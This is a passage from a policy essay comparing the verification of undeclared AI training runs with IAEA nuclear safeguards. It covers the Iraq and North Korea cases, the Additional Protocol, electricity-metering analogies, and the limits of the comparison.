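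Questioning the developer privately warns it of the investigation, so the investigator should save the raw data first. If people are in danger or the developer might destroy records, the investigator should go straight to the relevant authority. Publishing dated measurements with their error rates is a smaller step than accusing a company of hiding something, and it lets others repeat the test.

Governments that have agreed to inspections have further options. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation of the suspicious site or staff, then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off its AI chips while they investigate. They also suggest applying part of a penalty to an ambiguous violation, so that nobody can commit a serious breach through a series of ambiguous ones. A domestic regulator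 would find partial penalties hard to apply, because it normally has to establish a breach before imposing a fine.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been looking for undeclared activity for much longer than any AI regulator. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check it. Before 1991 the inspectors concentrated on what states had declared, but after the Gulf War that year they discovered that Iraq had secretly tried to build a bomb during the 1980s.

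Iraq had relied on "unsuspected and unwatched clandestine plants" rather than on diverting declared material, according to a history quoted in the IAEA's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997). The US congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that some of the secret work took place near sites that inspectors already visited.

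Some governments already had strong suspicions but did not share them with the agency, and newspapers had speculated for years without hard information. Hirsch (2004) reports pre-war estimates that Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb, and says its programme turned out to be far more advanced than almost anyone had thought. Uncovering and dismantling it took more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years, with unlimited access that the UN Security Council had granted.

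The agency did better in North Korea in 1992, where it had two kinds of evidence with no obvious shared source of error. Its analysis of plutonium samples showed that the country had understated its production, and satellite images showed what were probably undeclared waste stores. A laboratory error could not have affected the images. The agency's board backed a demand for a special inspection within four days, but North Korea refused.

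### What the Additional Protocol changed

In May 1997 the IAEA's board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that accepts it declares much more of its nuclear-related work. It also gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations the agency identifies, where they can take environmental samples. By June 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

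The protocol's access rights helped expose undeclared activity in Iran. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three locations that Iran had never declared and found man-made uranium particles at all three.

Wider access still doesn't prove that a state is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, but the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

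### Where the comparison fails

Uranium particles can remain at a site for years, but a model leaves no similar trace. An operator can copy the weights to another country and wipe the original, so an inspector who arrives later will find only chips. The best evidence of a finished training run is records that other people made at the time, such as electricity readings and archived satellite images.

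Nuclear inspectors can also compare the amount of material entering a plant with the amount leaving it. This doesn't work for models, because copying one leaves the original intact, but it does work for electricity. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, compared readings from its power lines with customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, and reports that the company eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%. But this method finds only unmetered power, so it would miss a developer that pays for its electricity.

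The amount inspectors need to detect is also less stable for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA counts roughly 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure doesn't shrink from year to year. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed international limits on training runs ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and expect the computation needed for dangerous abilities to keep falling. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

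A national AI regulator has one advantage over the IAEA, because the courts of the country where a company operates can order it to hand over its records. The IAEA can't force a state to admit its inspectors and can only refer a refusal to the Security Council.
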